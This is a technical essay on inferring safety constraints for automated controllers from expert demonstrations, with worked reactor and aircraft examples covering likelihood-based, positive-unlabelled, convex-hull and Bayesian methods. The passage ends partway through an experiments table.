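Suppose the crews of one aircraft type always lower the flaps between 150 and 180 knots. The true permitted range may be exactly 150 to 180, or it may extend to 200, and both fit the record. *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, a psychological study by Navarro, Dry and Lee of how people extrapolate from examples, explains that the choice between two such hypotheses depends on how the examples arose.

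One possibility is that the recorded speeds are independent random draws from the permitted range, which psychologists call strong sampling. The wider the range, the smaller the chance of drawing any particular speed from it, so each recorded speed favours the narrower range by the ratio of the two widths. For n speeds,

P(speeds | 150–180) / P(speeds | 150–200) = (50/30)ⁿ

This is about 13 after five flights and about 27,000 after 20. The effect is called the size principle. When two sets both contain all the examples, each further example makes the smaller set more plausible. Intuitively, if crews were free to use 180 to 200 knots, some would have done so by now.

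The other possibility is weak sampling, in which something unrelated to the limit produced the speeds and they happened to be permitted. Both ranges then account for the record equally well, so the ratio stays at 1 after any number of flights.

Inverse-constraint inference makes the strong assumption, but weights trajectories by reward. If crews were indifferent between all trajectories, every exp(R) would equal 1, Z(C) would count the permitted trajectories, and the likelihood would be 1/Z(C)ᴺ, which is exactly the size principle. With unequal rewards, Z(C) still measures the size of the permitted set, but gives more weight to trajectories with higher rewards.

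Most operating records look closer to weak sampling. A crew lowering the flaps follows the speed in the airline's procedure or another that air traffic control may assign, rather than choosing from all the speeds the structure would tolerate, and the autothrottle holds whichever speed the crew selects. The record would look much the same whether the structure could tolerate 185 knots or 250, so the thousandth flight adds very little information about the limit. Strong sampling is more believable for a plant operator who adjusts a process by hand, answers for its output and has tried many settings over the years, but only for the variables that this operator is free to adjust.

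Navarro and colleagues allow for mixtures. In their model each example is strongly sampled with probability θ and otherwise carries no information about the limit:

P(x | h) = (1 − θ)/|X| + θ/|h|

Here |h| is the size of the permitted set that contains x, and |X| the size of the whole range of possibilities. If the flaps could physically come down anywhere in a 100-knot range and θ is 0.1, each flight multiplies the odds of the narrower limit by only 1.12. Twenty flights multiply them by about 10, far below 27,000, but 200 flights multiply them by more than eight billion. Discounting each flight by a fixed amount slows the drift towards the smallest set but doesn't stop it, and airlines have far more than 200 flights.

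### When an absence is informative

*When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, a study of how people learn from missing events, distinguishes two explanations for an event's absence: the event is possible but has yet to happen, or it never happens. The study uses Bayes' rule to show that an absence should count for more the less one would have expected it.

If crews would do something on a fraction p of flights when allowed to, the chance that it never appears in n independent flights is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). The table uses an act that crews would choose once in 10,000 flights if it were allowed. Its last two columns give the probability that the act is forbidden, given that nobody has done it, for an analyst who initially put that probability at 50% or at 10%.

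| Flights | Chance of absence if permitted | Probability forbidden, from 50% | Probability forbidden, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 53% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 73% | 23% |
| 30,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 | 99.995% | 99.96% |

The absence of some conduct from the records of 10,000 flights is unremarkable, and the analyst's conclusion still depends heavily on their starting opinion. As the records grow to 100,000 flights, the absence comes to look decisive and the starting opinion hardly matters.

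An act's absence from the record is decisive only if p, the estimated chance per flight that a crew free to do it would do it, is right. Suppose free crews would do it once in a million flights. The chance of its being missing from 100,000 flights is then 0.90, so its absence is almost no evidence of a limit. The analyst gets p from the nominal model and can't check it directly against a record with no instance of the act. The number of flights, n, can also be misleading. If the act makes sense only on a short, wet runway with a tailwind, n should include only landings in those conditions, which may be a dozen out of 100,000.

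The table also assumes that flights are independent, which they are not. Pilots at one airline train on the same simulators, follow the same manual and copy their captains. Suppose the 100,000 flights come from 500 crews, each with a fixed habit, and one crew in 10,000 would habitually perform the act. The record then contains 500 independent choices, and the chance that the act never appears is 0.95. If the airline made the choice for every crew in its manual, the record contains only one independent choice.

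Navarro and colleagues illustrate this with beer. A drinker tries two bottles of one Australian lager, a bottle of another, and an Australian pale ale, and finds that all four are about 4.5% alcohol. The second bottle of the first lager adds no information, and the other two beers come from the same country and are often sold in the same bars, so the drinker should not be too surprised by a Belgian beer at 8.5%. Navarro and colleagues suggest treating n such observations as a smaller number, m = θn. For the 500 crews, θ would be 0.005. To estimate θ for a real airline, an analyst would have to find out why its flights resemble one another, and may not be able to learn that from the flight data alone.

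Shared conventions can produce absurd bans. For example, an airline might agree with controllers always to use the eastern of two equally short and equally safe arrival routes to an airport. The maximum entropy model assigns each route a probability of one half, so the probability of 20 flights without a western arrival is about one in a million. Banning the western route improves the fit by log 2, or 0.69, which is seven times Scobee and Sastry's threshold, even though all 20 flights follow from one arbitrary choice.

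### Costs that look like limits

All these calculations take the reward as given. The reactor analyst used output as the reward, but suppose that running hot also wears out seals, which reduces the reward by 4 per shift at 330 °C and by 8 at 340 °C. The net rewards of the five settings are then 0, 1, 2, −1 and −4. This changes neither the record of 20 shifts nor the rewards of the two settings in it. The table compares the three unused settings at the first step of the search.

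| Unused setting | Expected share, output only | Gain from a ban | Expected share, net of wear | Gain from a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 °C | 1.2% | 0.012 | 8.7% | 0.091 |
| 330 °C | 23.4% | 0.27 | 3.2% | 0.033 |
| 340 °C | 63.6% | 1.01 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

If the reward counts only output, the search goes on to forbid 340 and 330. When wear is also counted, no gain reaches 0.1, so the search stops at once and reports no limit. The harmless 300 setting is now the one whose absence is most suspicious.

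The record is only twice as probable under bans on 330 and 340 as under the wear costs, so an analyst with a mild prior belief in wear should keep that belief. A longer record could help. Under the wear model, 3.4% of shifts would run above 320, and if 200 shifts included none, the probability ratio would rise to about 900. But if the wear costs were high enough, no record that a plant could accumulate would distinguish them from a ban. If they were twice as high, almost no shifts would run above 320, and the ratio for the same 200 shifts would be only 1.13.

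As with the penalty and the constraint on the two routes, the difference appears only when conditions change. An owner might pay for new seals during a week of high electricity prices, but no price would justify melting the fuel.

Liu and colleagues say that the field avoids the ambiguity between rewards and constraints by assuming that rewards are observable, but a plant's rewards are only partly observable. The historian records throughput, but the crew may also care about overtime, an awkward valve that somebody has to reset by hand, or a manager who dislikes alarms. If the analyst leaves out a drawback that led the crew to avoid some conduct, that conduct looks more tempting than it was, and its absence looks like evidence of a limit. Leaving out a benefit has the reverse effect: if hot running earned a bonus that the analyst didn't know about, the analyst would underestimate the temptation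 and might miss a real limit. Omitted drawbacks are probably more common than omitted benefits, since an analyst usually starts from the plant's main output and has to discover the drawbacks one by one.

### Limits that leave no trace

Inverse-constraint inference can also forbid too little. In one of Scobee and Sastry's tests, a simulated agent crosses a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right by the shortest route it can find. The true system does not allow diagonal moves up and to the left. The search found other constraints but not this one, because such a move would hardly ever help an agent reach the bottom-right corner.

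Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, build this blind spot into their definition of a correct answer. They compare each action with the expert's policy using its reward advantage, which is how much more the expert would earn by taking that action now and then carrying on as usual. There are three cases:

- **Expert-consistent:** the expert sometimes takes the action, so it costs no more than the expert's usual conduct.
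- **Constraint-violating:** the expert never takes the action although it has a positive advantage, so it must cost more.
- **Non-critical:** the expert never takes the action and it has no advantage, so the definition requires its cost to be no higher than the expert's.

Suppose every reactor crew had run at 320 °C. The advantages of 330 and 340 would be 1 and 2, so both would violate the constraint. The advantages of 310 and 300 would be −1 and −2, so both would be non-critical. For a hard limit, the expert's cost is zero and costs cannot be negative. The definition therefore assigns 310 and 300 a cost of zero and permits them, solely because they produce less.

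This does no harm while the controller has the same goal as the crews, because running cool is no more rewarding for it than it was for them. But the owner might want low output overnight and reverse the rewards, so that 300 earns 4 and 340 earns nothing. The maximum entropy model would then put 64% of shifts at 300, a setting no crew ever used. If running that cool is dangerous, the inferred constraint would not prevent it. The analyst could lower the threshold until the search also bans low-reward settings, but that would ban the harmless ones along with the dangerous ones, since both are equally absent from the records.

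Ties in reward also cause problems. Yue and colleagues illustrate their idea with paths on a grid, where they treat a path that departs from the expert's but earns the same reward as a violation. Their formal condition, however, counts an action with zero advantage as non-critical. For the airport with two equal arrival routes, the grid illustration would ban the western route but the formal condition would permit it, and nobody could tell from the recorded flights which is right.

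### How much evidence would identify the limit

Kim and colleagues work out what it would take to recover a constraint exactly. They describe each policy by a list of how often it uses each state-action pair, and a constraint by a list of what each pair costs. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the policy's total cost. The policies whose total cost equals the permitted limit lie on a flat surface, and finding the constraint means finding how that surface is tilted.

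Two points fix a line in a plane, and three fix a plane in ordinary space. In general, fixing a flat boundary takes as many independent points as there are dimensions, which here is the number of states multiplied by the number of actions. The analyst therefore needs that many expert policies. Each must be the best for its own task, none may be a mixture of the others, and the constraint must reduce the expert's reward in every task. A plant with ten variables, each divided into ten bands, and five possible actions has 50 billion state-action pairs, so the analyst would need 50 billion tasks, but most plants have only a handful.

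Kim and colleagues conclude that recovering the exact constraint is too strong a goal. If two constraints differ only in states the expert never visits, the demonstrations can't distinguish them, and the difference may not matter if the controller never has a reason to visit those states either. They aim instead for a constraint that keeps a controller about as safe as the experts on average, over new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the recorded ones. This aim is sensible for a household robot with many similar chores. An average is less reassuring for a reactor, and if the owner changes the plant's purpose, its tasks no longer come from the original distribution.

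Yue and colleagues also give up on a single answer and try to recover the whole set of cost functions that would make the expert's conduct optimal. Even this requires knowing the expert's policy in every state where one exists. An operating record shows only what crews did in the situations they met, so the analyst has to estimate the rest, along with the system's dynamics. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, their bound on error in the reward advantage multiplies any error in the predicted value of the next state by 198. Another term in the bound grows as the smallest positive advantage shrinks, which suggests that the hardest limits to estimate reliably are those the expert would gain little by breaking. These are worst-case bounds, and typical errors may be much smaller.

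### The point of no return

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the inferred constraint could still differ from the danger the experts had in mind, even if the reward were right and the experts had visited every state they could safely visit.

Control engineers call the states in which the accident has already happened the failure set, F. For an aircraft, this might be contact with the ground. The backward reachable tube contains F and every state from which no control policy can guarantee that the system stays out of F, given the worst disturbances the model allows. In the aircraft example, it includes states in which the aircraft is still flying but sinking too fast to pull up in time.

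An aircraft sinking at speed w that can accelerate upwards at a needs a height of w²/(2a) to level out, and this height is the depth of the tube. At a sink speed of 20 metres per second, an aircraft that can accelerate upwards at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres. One that manages only 2.5 m/s² needs 80 metres, so its tube is twice as deep even though the ground is in the same place.

Qadri and colleagues first prove that an expert who avoids F and an expert who avoids the whole tube behave identically. Anyone who enters the tube ends up in F, so an expert who never reaches F never enters the tube. The tube also contains F, so an expert who stays out of the tube stays out of F. An observer therefore cannot tell from safe demonstrations which of the two the expert was avoiding.

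They then show that the inference settles on the tube. In the first round, with no constraints yet, the learner's policy has some chance of visiting every state. A classifier then compares how often the learner and the expert visit each state. The best possible classifier gives each state the score

c(s) = log(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s))

where ρ is the frequency of visits. The score is infinite wherever the expert never goes and finite everywhere else. If the expert visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally, the infinite scores mark the tube exactly.

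That last condition matters most. If the crews left some safe states unvisited, those states also get infinite scores, and the classifier arrives at the trivial solution of forbidding everything the experts did not do. The tube is therefore the best case. Qadri and colleagues accept that full coverage is difficult to guarantee in practice and suggest demonstrations from many tasks to improve it.

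The treatment of disturbances leaves a smaller gap. The definition puts a state in the tube if the worst wind would make failure unavoidable, but real wind is seldom that bad, so a crew might stray into the tube on a calm day and recover. The record would then include that state, its score would be finite, and the method would class it as permitted. Many such recoveries could make the inferred limit too loose.

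Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle. One version could change its speed and direction sharply, and the other had less than half as much control. They trained expert drivers that knew where the obstacle was and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals. They then inferred a constraint for each car with Kim and colleagues' algorithm and separately computed the true tubes with a numerical solver. The inferred regions resembled the tubes. The agile car's region was close to the obstacle, and the other car's was visibly larger. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations. Because the test used a single simulated system with three state variables, it illustrates the theorem more than it shows how well the method would work on an aircraft. Other researchers may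 have overlooked the effect because they often use agile simulated robots, for which the tube and the failure set nearly coincide.

For a controller on the same aircraft, the tube is arguably more useful than the failure set, because it already includes the room needed to recover. But a constraint inferred from the sluggish aircraft would forbid the agile one from sinking at 20 metres per second anywhere below 80 metres, although the agile aircraft can recover from 40. Qadri and colleagues show that a controller becomes too cautious when its constraint was inferred from a less agile system.

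When a constraint inferred from an agile aircraft is applied to a sluggish one, the result depends on how the controller uses the constraint. A controller that plans ahead with an accurate model of its own aircraft will calculate that it must start levelling out by 80 metres to stay out of the forbidden region further down. Qadri and colleagues find that such planning adds no excess caution when the first system was so agile that its tube equalled the failure set, though it can when the first system was only moderately agile. An alarm that only checks whether the current state is forbidden would be dangerous, because at 60 metres it would not sound even though the sluggish aircraft could no longer avoid the ground.

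The same problem can arise when the operator changes but the aircraft does not. A crew that takes two seconds to react while sinking at 20 metres per second descends another 40 metres before responding, so a pilot in the agile aircraft also needs 80 metres. An automated controller that reacts almost at once needs little more than 40. If it inherits a limit inferred from the crew's flights, part of that limit reflects human reaction time, but the flight data do not show how much.

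## Rules for choosing among limits that all fit the record

Many different limits fit the same compliant-only record, so a method needs a further rule for handling them. The rule may favour the limit that forbids least, permit only blends of conduct already in the record, or keep every candidate and give each a probability. None of these rules adds evidence, and each leads to different mistakes about conduct the record doesn't cover.

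### Forbidding as little as possible

Most methods look for the smallest constraint that explains the record. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the general aim of ICRL. The case for it is strong, because a ban that explains nothing hinders the owner whenever a new task calls for the forbidden conduct, and a short list is easier to check. A plant engineer can discuss bans on 330 and 340 °C, but not a list of 381 forbidden temperatures, each specified to a tenth of a degree.

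One way to keep the constraint small is to limit the candidates to a library that engineers consider plausible. For the reactor, the library might contain only caps of the form "no hotter than T". A cap at 320 °C explains why crews avoided 330 and 340, and no cap can forbid 314.3 while permitting 314.4. But the library determines only the form of the limit. If crews can choose any temperature, caps at 325 and 320 both fit the 20 shifts, and 320 has the higher likelihood because it rules out more of the temperatures crews could have chosen. The inferred cap is therefore the temperature of the hottest recorded shift, even if the true limit is 329. And if the danger is heating the plant too quickly, a library of temperature caps does not include the limit that matters.

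The alternative is to charge for each ban. The analyst then looks for the constraint that maximises

log P(D | C) − m|C|

where |C| is the number of bans and m is the charge for each. Over 20 shifts, banning 340 raises the log-likelihood by 20.2, banning 330 adds 20.7, and banning 300 adds only 1.9. With m = 5, the first two bans survive and the third does not. In Bayesian terms, this charge amounts to starting with odds of 148 to 1 against each ban.

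Unlike Scobee and Sastry's threshold, which applies to the improvement per shift, this penalty matters less as the record grows. After 200 shifts, the ban on 300 scores 18.9 and passes easily. Accepting it is reasonable if the shifts are independent, but a mistake if one shared habit produced them all.

Both versions tend to miss limits on rare conduct. Suppose crews free to perform some act would do so once in 10,000 flights. Forbidding it improves the fit by about 0.0001 per flight, so with m = 5, inferring the ban would take a record of about 50,000 flights. With a threshold of 0.1 per flight, no record would be long enough, because the act would have to occur on at least about 9.5% of free crews' flights. Many safety limits concern situations far rarer than 9.5% of flights.

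Anwar and colleagues' penalty on low feasibility values does the same job for neural networks. As Liu and colleagues write this sparsity regulariser, it is the average of 1 − ζ(ξ), where ζ(ξ) is the feasibility of a trajectory. Training therefore maximises

L(θ) − δ E[1 − ζ_θ(ξ)]

and a larger δ makes the network more permissive. This charges for the amount of conduct forbidden, not for the number of separate bans. Because it averages over trajectories, it has no direct effect in places that no trajectory reaches, where the network extrapolates from whatever it learned nearby.

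More than one smallest constraint may fit the record. Suppose crews never use a fast start-up that takes a plant first through high pressure and then through high temperature. Forbidding either state would explain why they avoid it, so a rule that favours small constraints will forbid only one. If it forbids high pressure but the danger was high temperature, a controller could still reach high temperature by another route.

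### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

*Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) uses a technique from classification problems in which only one class has labels. It treats states in the demonstrations as positive examples because it assumes they are all feasible. It leaves states from a policy that collects more reward than the experts unlabelled, because the policy has presumably broken a limit somewhere but most of the states along its path may be safe.

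Write c = 1 if a state is feasible and l = 1 if the example comes from a demonstration. Peng and Billard assume that the experts' examples are "selected completely at random" from the feasible ones. This means that a feasible example has the same chance f of coming from a demonstration, whatever the state. It follows that

P(c = 1 | s) = P(l = 1 | s) / f

An ordinary classifier can estimate P(l = 1 | s) by learning to distinguish the experts' states from the policy's. The method then treats a state as feasible if this estimate is above 0.5f, instead of the usual 0.5. For example, if experts account for one in four visits to a state, the usual threshold would classify it as infeasible. But if f is 0.4, the state has a 0.25/0.4 = 62.5% probability of being feasible, so the method permits it. This correction matters because the experts and the policy share so much of their route.

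The assumption is demanding because it requires experts to visit the feasible states in the same proportions as the learner's policy does. Peng and Billard illustrate it with a robot that earns reward for running around a wide circle, while walls confine the robot to a narrower strip, where the expert and the policy behave alike. Airline crews who always take the eastern of two equally good arrival routes would violate the assumption, because the policy would use both. The classifier would find no expert examples on the western route, and no value of f would make the method permit it. As under strong sampling, the crews' habit would count as evidence of a limit.

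The analyst also has to choose f. One estimate is the classifier's highest output on any demonstrated state, but the analyst can also set f to reflect a belief about how much of the state space is forbidden, with higher values forbidding more. Peng and Billard tuned f by hand in their experiments. They also found that once the policy learns to avoid a forbidden region, it stops producing examples there, and the network can drift back to permitting it. To prevent this, they save the states that look most clearly infeasible in each round and keep training the network on them.

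In their second version, *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard (2024) drop the assumption about random selection, which they say could be unrealistic. They instead measure how far each of the policy's states is from the nearest demonstrated ones. States farther away than a threshold d are added to the reliably infeasible data used to train the classifier. This version assumes only that every state is either feasible or not.

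The distance threshold d now serves the purpose that f did. With d near zero, the method forbids almost everything the experts did not do, which is the trivial solution. A larger d permits values in small gaps, so 314.3 °C would stay permitted, but so would a real hazard close to normal operation. Peng and Billard admit that choosing d can be tricky. For an 18-variable robot, they guessed that about 80% of the policy's states were infeasible and set d to match. In one simulated task, the learned constraint covered 94% of the truly forbidden region, but over half of what it forbade was safe.

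Distance is also a crude measure of danger. A plant running 5 °C hotter than in any recorded shift is as far from the record as one running 5 °C cooler. When the variables have different units, Peng and Billard rescale each one to the same spread, so the result depends on how much each variable varied in the data. A pressure that should never change by more than 1 bar might need a much tighter threshold than a temperature that can safely vary by 30 °C.

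This version lets the analyst set how far short of the best permitted conduct the experts may fall, which would help with ordinary operating records. If that allowance is 3%, an alternative has to earn about 3% more than the expert before it counts as evidence of a limit. If crews habitually fly a route that is 2% worse than the best, their habit would then not count as evidence that the better route is forbidden.

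### Permitting only blends of demonstrated conduct

All the methods so far require knowledge of what the experts were trying to achieve. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement by identifying what can be proved safe from the record. If several ways of running a plant are safe, then under certain conditions any blend of them is also safe.

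They describe each policy π by a list of averages, m(π), such as its average temperature and pressure. (Their version uses discounted totals, which behave the same way.) Each unknown limit j is a cap on a weighted sum of these averages:

cⱼ · m(π) ≤ ξⱼ

The learner knows neither the weights cⱼ nor the cap ξⱼ. It has k demonstrated policies π₁ to π_k, and it treats a policy as safe if its averages are a blend of theirs:

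S = {π : m(π) = Σ wᵢ m(πᵢ), with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1}

This set is called the convex hull. For two averages, it is the shape that a rubber band would form around the demonstrated points. The proof that everything inside is safe takes one line:

cⱼ · m(π) = Σ wᵢ cⱼ · m(πᵢ) ≤ Σ wᵢ ξⱼ = ξⱼ

Suppose three crews run a chemical plant at averages of 300 °C and 10 bar, 320 °C and 12 bar, and 310 °C and 16 bar. A controller that averages 312 °C and 12 bar is inside the triangle, because its averages are a blend of the crews' with weights 0.32, 0.52 and 0.16:

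0.32 × 300 + 0.52 × 320 + 0.16 × 310 = 312

0.32 × 10 + 0.52 × 12 + 0.16 × 16 = 12

A controller that averages 325 °C and 11 bar is outside, since no blend of the three can be hotter than 320.

The hull method requires only that the crews acted safely. They could have been maximising output, protecting the seals or following habit, and they need not have been good at their jobs. This is the method's main strength, because it avoids the confusion between costs and limits that affects the likelihood methods. It works best if the three crews had different goals, since crews who all behave alike produce a very small hull.

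#### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on the choice of averages. Suppose a pump in this plant vibrates dangerously between 12.5 and 13 bar, and every crew passes through that band quickly. A controller that holds the plant at 310 °C and 12.67 bar would stay in the band, yet the method classifies it as safe because that point is at the centre of the triangle. The theorem does not apply because the safety limit here is not a cap on a weighted sum of temperature and pressure.

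Averages can also hide peaks. A controller could average 312 °C by spending half its time at 290 and half at 334. To rule this out, the list would need something like the share of time spent above 325 °C. Lindner and colleagues included indicators for crashing and leaving the road in their driving simulation, but those dangers were already known. An analyst looking for an unknown limit could instead record the share of time spent in every small band of temperature and pressure. With finitely many bands, any cost that depends only on the band is a weighted sum of these shares, so the linearity assumption holds automatically. But any band that no crew used has a share of zero in every demonstration, and therefore in every blend, so the method forbids it, which leads back to the trivial solution.

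In practice, the analyst also has to estimate each policy's averages from a limited number of runs. Lindner and colleagues show that the guarantee then holds approximately and with high probability. To be stricter, the analyst can keep only the points that are inside the hull for every combination of averages within the error ranges. If those ranges are wide, there may be no such points.

#### The price of certainty

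The hull is the largest set that the demonstrations can prove safe. Lindner and colleagues show that, for any policy outside it, some set of limits would make that policy unsafe and still leave every demonstrated policy optimal for some reward. The record cannot rule out that the true limits run exactly along the edges of the triangle.

The result can be far too cautious. Running at 300 °C and 12 bar is outside the triangle, although one crew ran at 300 °C and another ran hotter at 12 bar. An engineer who knows that lowering the temperature or pressure never adds to the danger could permit it, but the record does not show this.

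The method becomes more cautious as the number of averages grows. A hull has volume only if there is at least one more policy than there are averages, so a plant with 100 independent averages needs at least 101 distinct policies. With fewer, the hull is flat in some directions, and the method permits almost no movement along them.

If the demonstrations are optimal and future tasks resemble past ones, the hull eventually contains the best safe policy for almost every task, though this may take a long time. Lindner and colleagues' bound grows with the number of corners in the true safe set. For a triangle, 244 demonstrated policies are enough to keep the chance of missing the best policy to at most 5%. With six averages and 20 limits, the true set could have around 8,000 corners, which raises the bound to about 1.9 million policies. The bound is for the worst case, but few plants have even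 244 distinct ways of operating.

Assuming optimal experts also makes it possible to prove some conduct unsafe. The crew at 320 °C and 12 bar matches a blend of 325 °C and 11 bar (71%), 310 °C and 16 bar (21%), and 300 °C and 10 bar (7%). Suppose this crew's reward, like the limits, is a weighted sum of the averages. Unless all three ingredients earn the same reward, one of them earns more than the blend, and an optimal crew would have chosen it if it were permitted. The other two are known to be safe, so 325 °C and 11 bar must be forbidden.

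The same reasoning leaves 300 °C and 12 bar undecided. Lindner and colleagues can therefore sort conduct into safe, unsafe and unknown, which is more informative than a single boundary. The "safe" verdicts assume only that crews operated safely, but the "unsafe" verdicts also assume that they operated optimally, so conduct that crews avoided out of habit could be wrongly classed as unsafe.

### Giving every possible limit a probability

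A Bayesian analyst doesn't have to pick one constraint. Bayes' rule gives each candidate C a probability in light of the record D:

P(C | D) = P(D | C) P(C) / Σ P(D | C′) P(C′)

P(C) is how plausible the constraint was beforehand, and the sum runs over all candidates. Suppose the analyst initially gives each of the reactor's three unused settings an independent 10% chance of being forbidden. After 20 shifts, bans on 330 and 340 are practically certain, while the ban on 300 has a probability of 42%. A search that returns one constraint would have to report 300 as either forbidden or permitted.

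This kind of uncertainty is useful. In their survey, Liu and colleagues group these methods with others designed for demonstrations that cover only part of the environment. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown published a Bayesian method in 2022. According to *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, it needs no model of how the system behaves but works only with a finite set of states and actions.

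For continuous problems, Liu, Luo and their co-authors propose a variational method, meaning one that replaces the exact probabilities with the closest match from a simpler family. Their network gives each state and action a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. Here the number is the feasibility ζ. A Beta(9, 1) distribution and a Beta(90, 10) distribution both have an average of 0.9, but the second is much narrower, as though it rested on ten times as much evidence. Training maximises

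E_q[log P(D | ζ)] − KL(q ‖ p)

where q is the learned distribution and p is the prior. The first term rewards a good fit, and the second measures how far q has moved from p. If the prior considers most conduct feasible, the second term works like a sparsity penalty, and it also controls how certain the network becomes.

The Beta distributions describe uncertainty best where there is data. To save computation, Liu and colleagues sum the second term only over states and actions in the data. In a region that neither the experts nor the policy visited, neither term directly affects the distribution, which instead reflects how the network extrapolates. A narrow distribution there is therefore no evidence that the network has learned anything about that region.

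#### Choosing a level of confidence

Earlier methods usually reduced the distribution to its average before using it. The average doesn't reflect how sure the analyst needs to be, and it may be looser than the true constraint. With the confidence-aware method, the analyst chooses a confidence level, and the method is designed to return a constraint at least as restrictive as the true one with that probability.

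The method replaces the average feasibility with a low quantile. At 90% confidence, it uses the value that the true feasibility has a 90% chance of exceeding. The network compares a new trajectory with every demonstration, and each comparison adds a fractional count for or against feasibility. If all the counts are favourable, the equivalent of one similar demonstration gives a Beta(2, 1) distribution, which has an average of 0.67 but a 10% quantile of only 0.32. The quantile rises to 0.77 with eight similar demonstrations and 0.95 with 49. Unfamiliar conduct is therefore close to forbidden at first, and the constraint loosens as similar demonstrations accumulate.

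The analyst can test whether the record is long enough by checking whether the controller can reach the required output under the inferred constraint. If it can't, the analyst can collect more demonstrations or accept less confidence. In the simulations, lower confidence led to higher reward but also more violations.

The confidence level, however, applies to one trajectory at a time. If a limit had 20 separate parts and the method were independently right about each with 95% probability, it would be right about all of them only 36% of the time. The confidence level is also not the share of runs that will be safe, because a constraint that is slightly too loose might lead to violations on every run or on none, depending on where the controller goes to earn reward. The experiments nevertheless compare the two by checking whether 70% confidence keeps violations below 30%, and one of the simulated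 tasks missed that target.

#### Confidence in the wrong model

All these probabilities also depend on the model of the expert. The table shows how much they change for the reactor when the analyst varies only the assumptions about the crews, keeping the same 20 shifts and 10% starting probabilities.

| What the crews cared about | Probability that 300 °C is forbidden | Probability that 330 °C is forbidden |
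|---|---|---|
| Output, as first assumed | 42% | over 99.9% |
| Output, half as strongly | 87% | over 99.9% |
| Output, twice as strongly | 13% | over 99.9% |
| Output and wear on the seals | 41% | 18% |

An analyst who forgets about the seals is almost certain that 330 is forbidden, and a longer record from the same crews would strengthen that belief. The calculation measures the uncertainty from having few shifts, but not the chance that the assumptions about the crews are wrong. The analyst could account for that chance by adding wear as another possible explanation and averaging over all of them, but this helps only with explanations that somebody has thought of.

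The counts have the same weakness, because a method that adds up similarities can treat a thousand flights flown from one manual as overwhelming support. The paper on the confidence-aware method states that the method assumes a known reward and experts who never make mistakes, and that it cannot guarantee a controller will stay within the true limit.

### Which mistake costs less

The choice of rule should depend on what each mistake would cost. Suppose some conduct has probability p of being unsafe. Forbidding it loses a benefit G if it was safe, and permitting it causes harm H if it was not. Forbidding it is the better choice when

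p > G / (G + H)

If the limit protects seals that cost about as much as the extra output is worth, the cut-off is 50%. The analyst can then allow 300 °C, because the probability that it is forbidden is only 42%. A sparse constraint is a sensible choice here, since its typical mistake is to miss a limit, and that will show up in the plant's maintenance bills. The same applies to limits on comfort or product quality, and to hazards that a reliable trip would stop in time.

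If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, the cut-off falls to about 0.1%, and the prior determines the verdict in most cases. Conduct with a 10% prior probability of being unsafe stays at 10% if the record contains no evidence about it, which is 100 times the cut-off. A careful Bayesian analyst would therefore forbid nearly everything unfamiliar, much as the convex hull does. Since a wrong assumption about the crews can move a probability from 18% to over 99.9%, the analyst should also place little trust in a calculated figure of 0.05%. For severe and irreversible harm, the hull has the advantage that its "safe" verdicts do not depend on knowing why the crews behaved as they did.

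An overly strict limit does little harm only if the controller has something safe to do when it runs out of permitted options. In Lindner and colleagues' driving simulation, the fallback was to stop before the intersection and receive no reward. A plant may be able to shut down or return control to its operators, but an aircraft in flight can't stop. After a loss of cabin pressure, its crew may need to descend much faster than on any flight in a routine record. A limit inferred from those flights could forbid the descent, so a cautious rule may be more dangerous in an emergency than a looser one.

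## Experiments in which the true limit is known

In a simulation, researchers can choose a limit, show the learner only the conduct of experts who respect it, and then compare the inferred limit with the real one. They can count how often the method labels safe conduct as unsafe and how often it labels unsafe conduct as safe. Not every study reports both kinds of error, and some common scores hide one of them.

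### A grid and a floor

Scobee and Sastry ran their greedy search on 100 demonstrations from the 9-by-9 grid, where the agent earns more for a shorter route. The search identified a forbidden feature, then a forbidden action, then forbidden states, all of which matched the true system. It did not identify the ban on the diagonal move, which a sensible agent would have avoided even without the ban.

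They then varied the number of demonstrations and the stopping threshold, averaging each result over ten fresh sets of demonstrations. They measured the false positive rate, the share of inferred constraints that the true system does not contain. It rose when they lowered the threshold, because the search then accepted constraints that explained little, and it fell as they added demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the record closely but many of its constraints were false, so a good fit to a short record is weak evidence that the inferred limits are correct.

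In Scobee and Sastry's second test, sixteen volunteers walked across a floor with an obstacle in the middle. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into cells one foot square. They took the reward from earlier walks across the same floor without the obstacle, so they knew more about what the walkers wanted than a plant analyst usually would. The search found the obstacle but marked only some of its cells, though these were enough to make the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three cells that were not part of the obstacle. A lower threshold would have filled in the rest of the obstacle but might have added more false cells.

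### Which way the estimate errs

The direction of an error is easiest to see when the unknown limit is a single number. Zhang and colleagues used limits of this kind with simulated robots in the simplest of their three sets of experiments. In two of the tests, a robot may not go further back than a certain position, and the learner knows everything about the limit except that position. A higher estimate of the position puts more ground off limits.

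They compared two methods. One applies the KKT conditions to a single expert run, using a learned model of how the robot moves. The other, a 2024 method called ICSDICE, compares expert data with a second set of runs that may break the limit.

| Robot | True limit | KKT estimate | ICSDICE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −3.0 | −2.98 (forbids 0.02 too much) | −1.23 (forbids 1.77 too much) |
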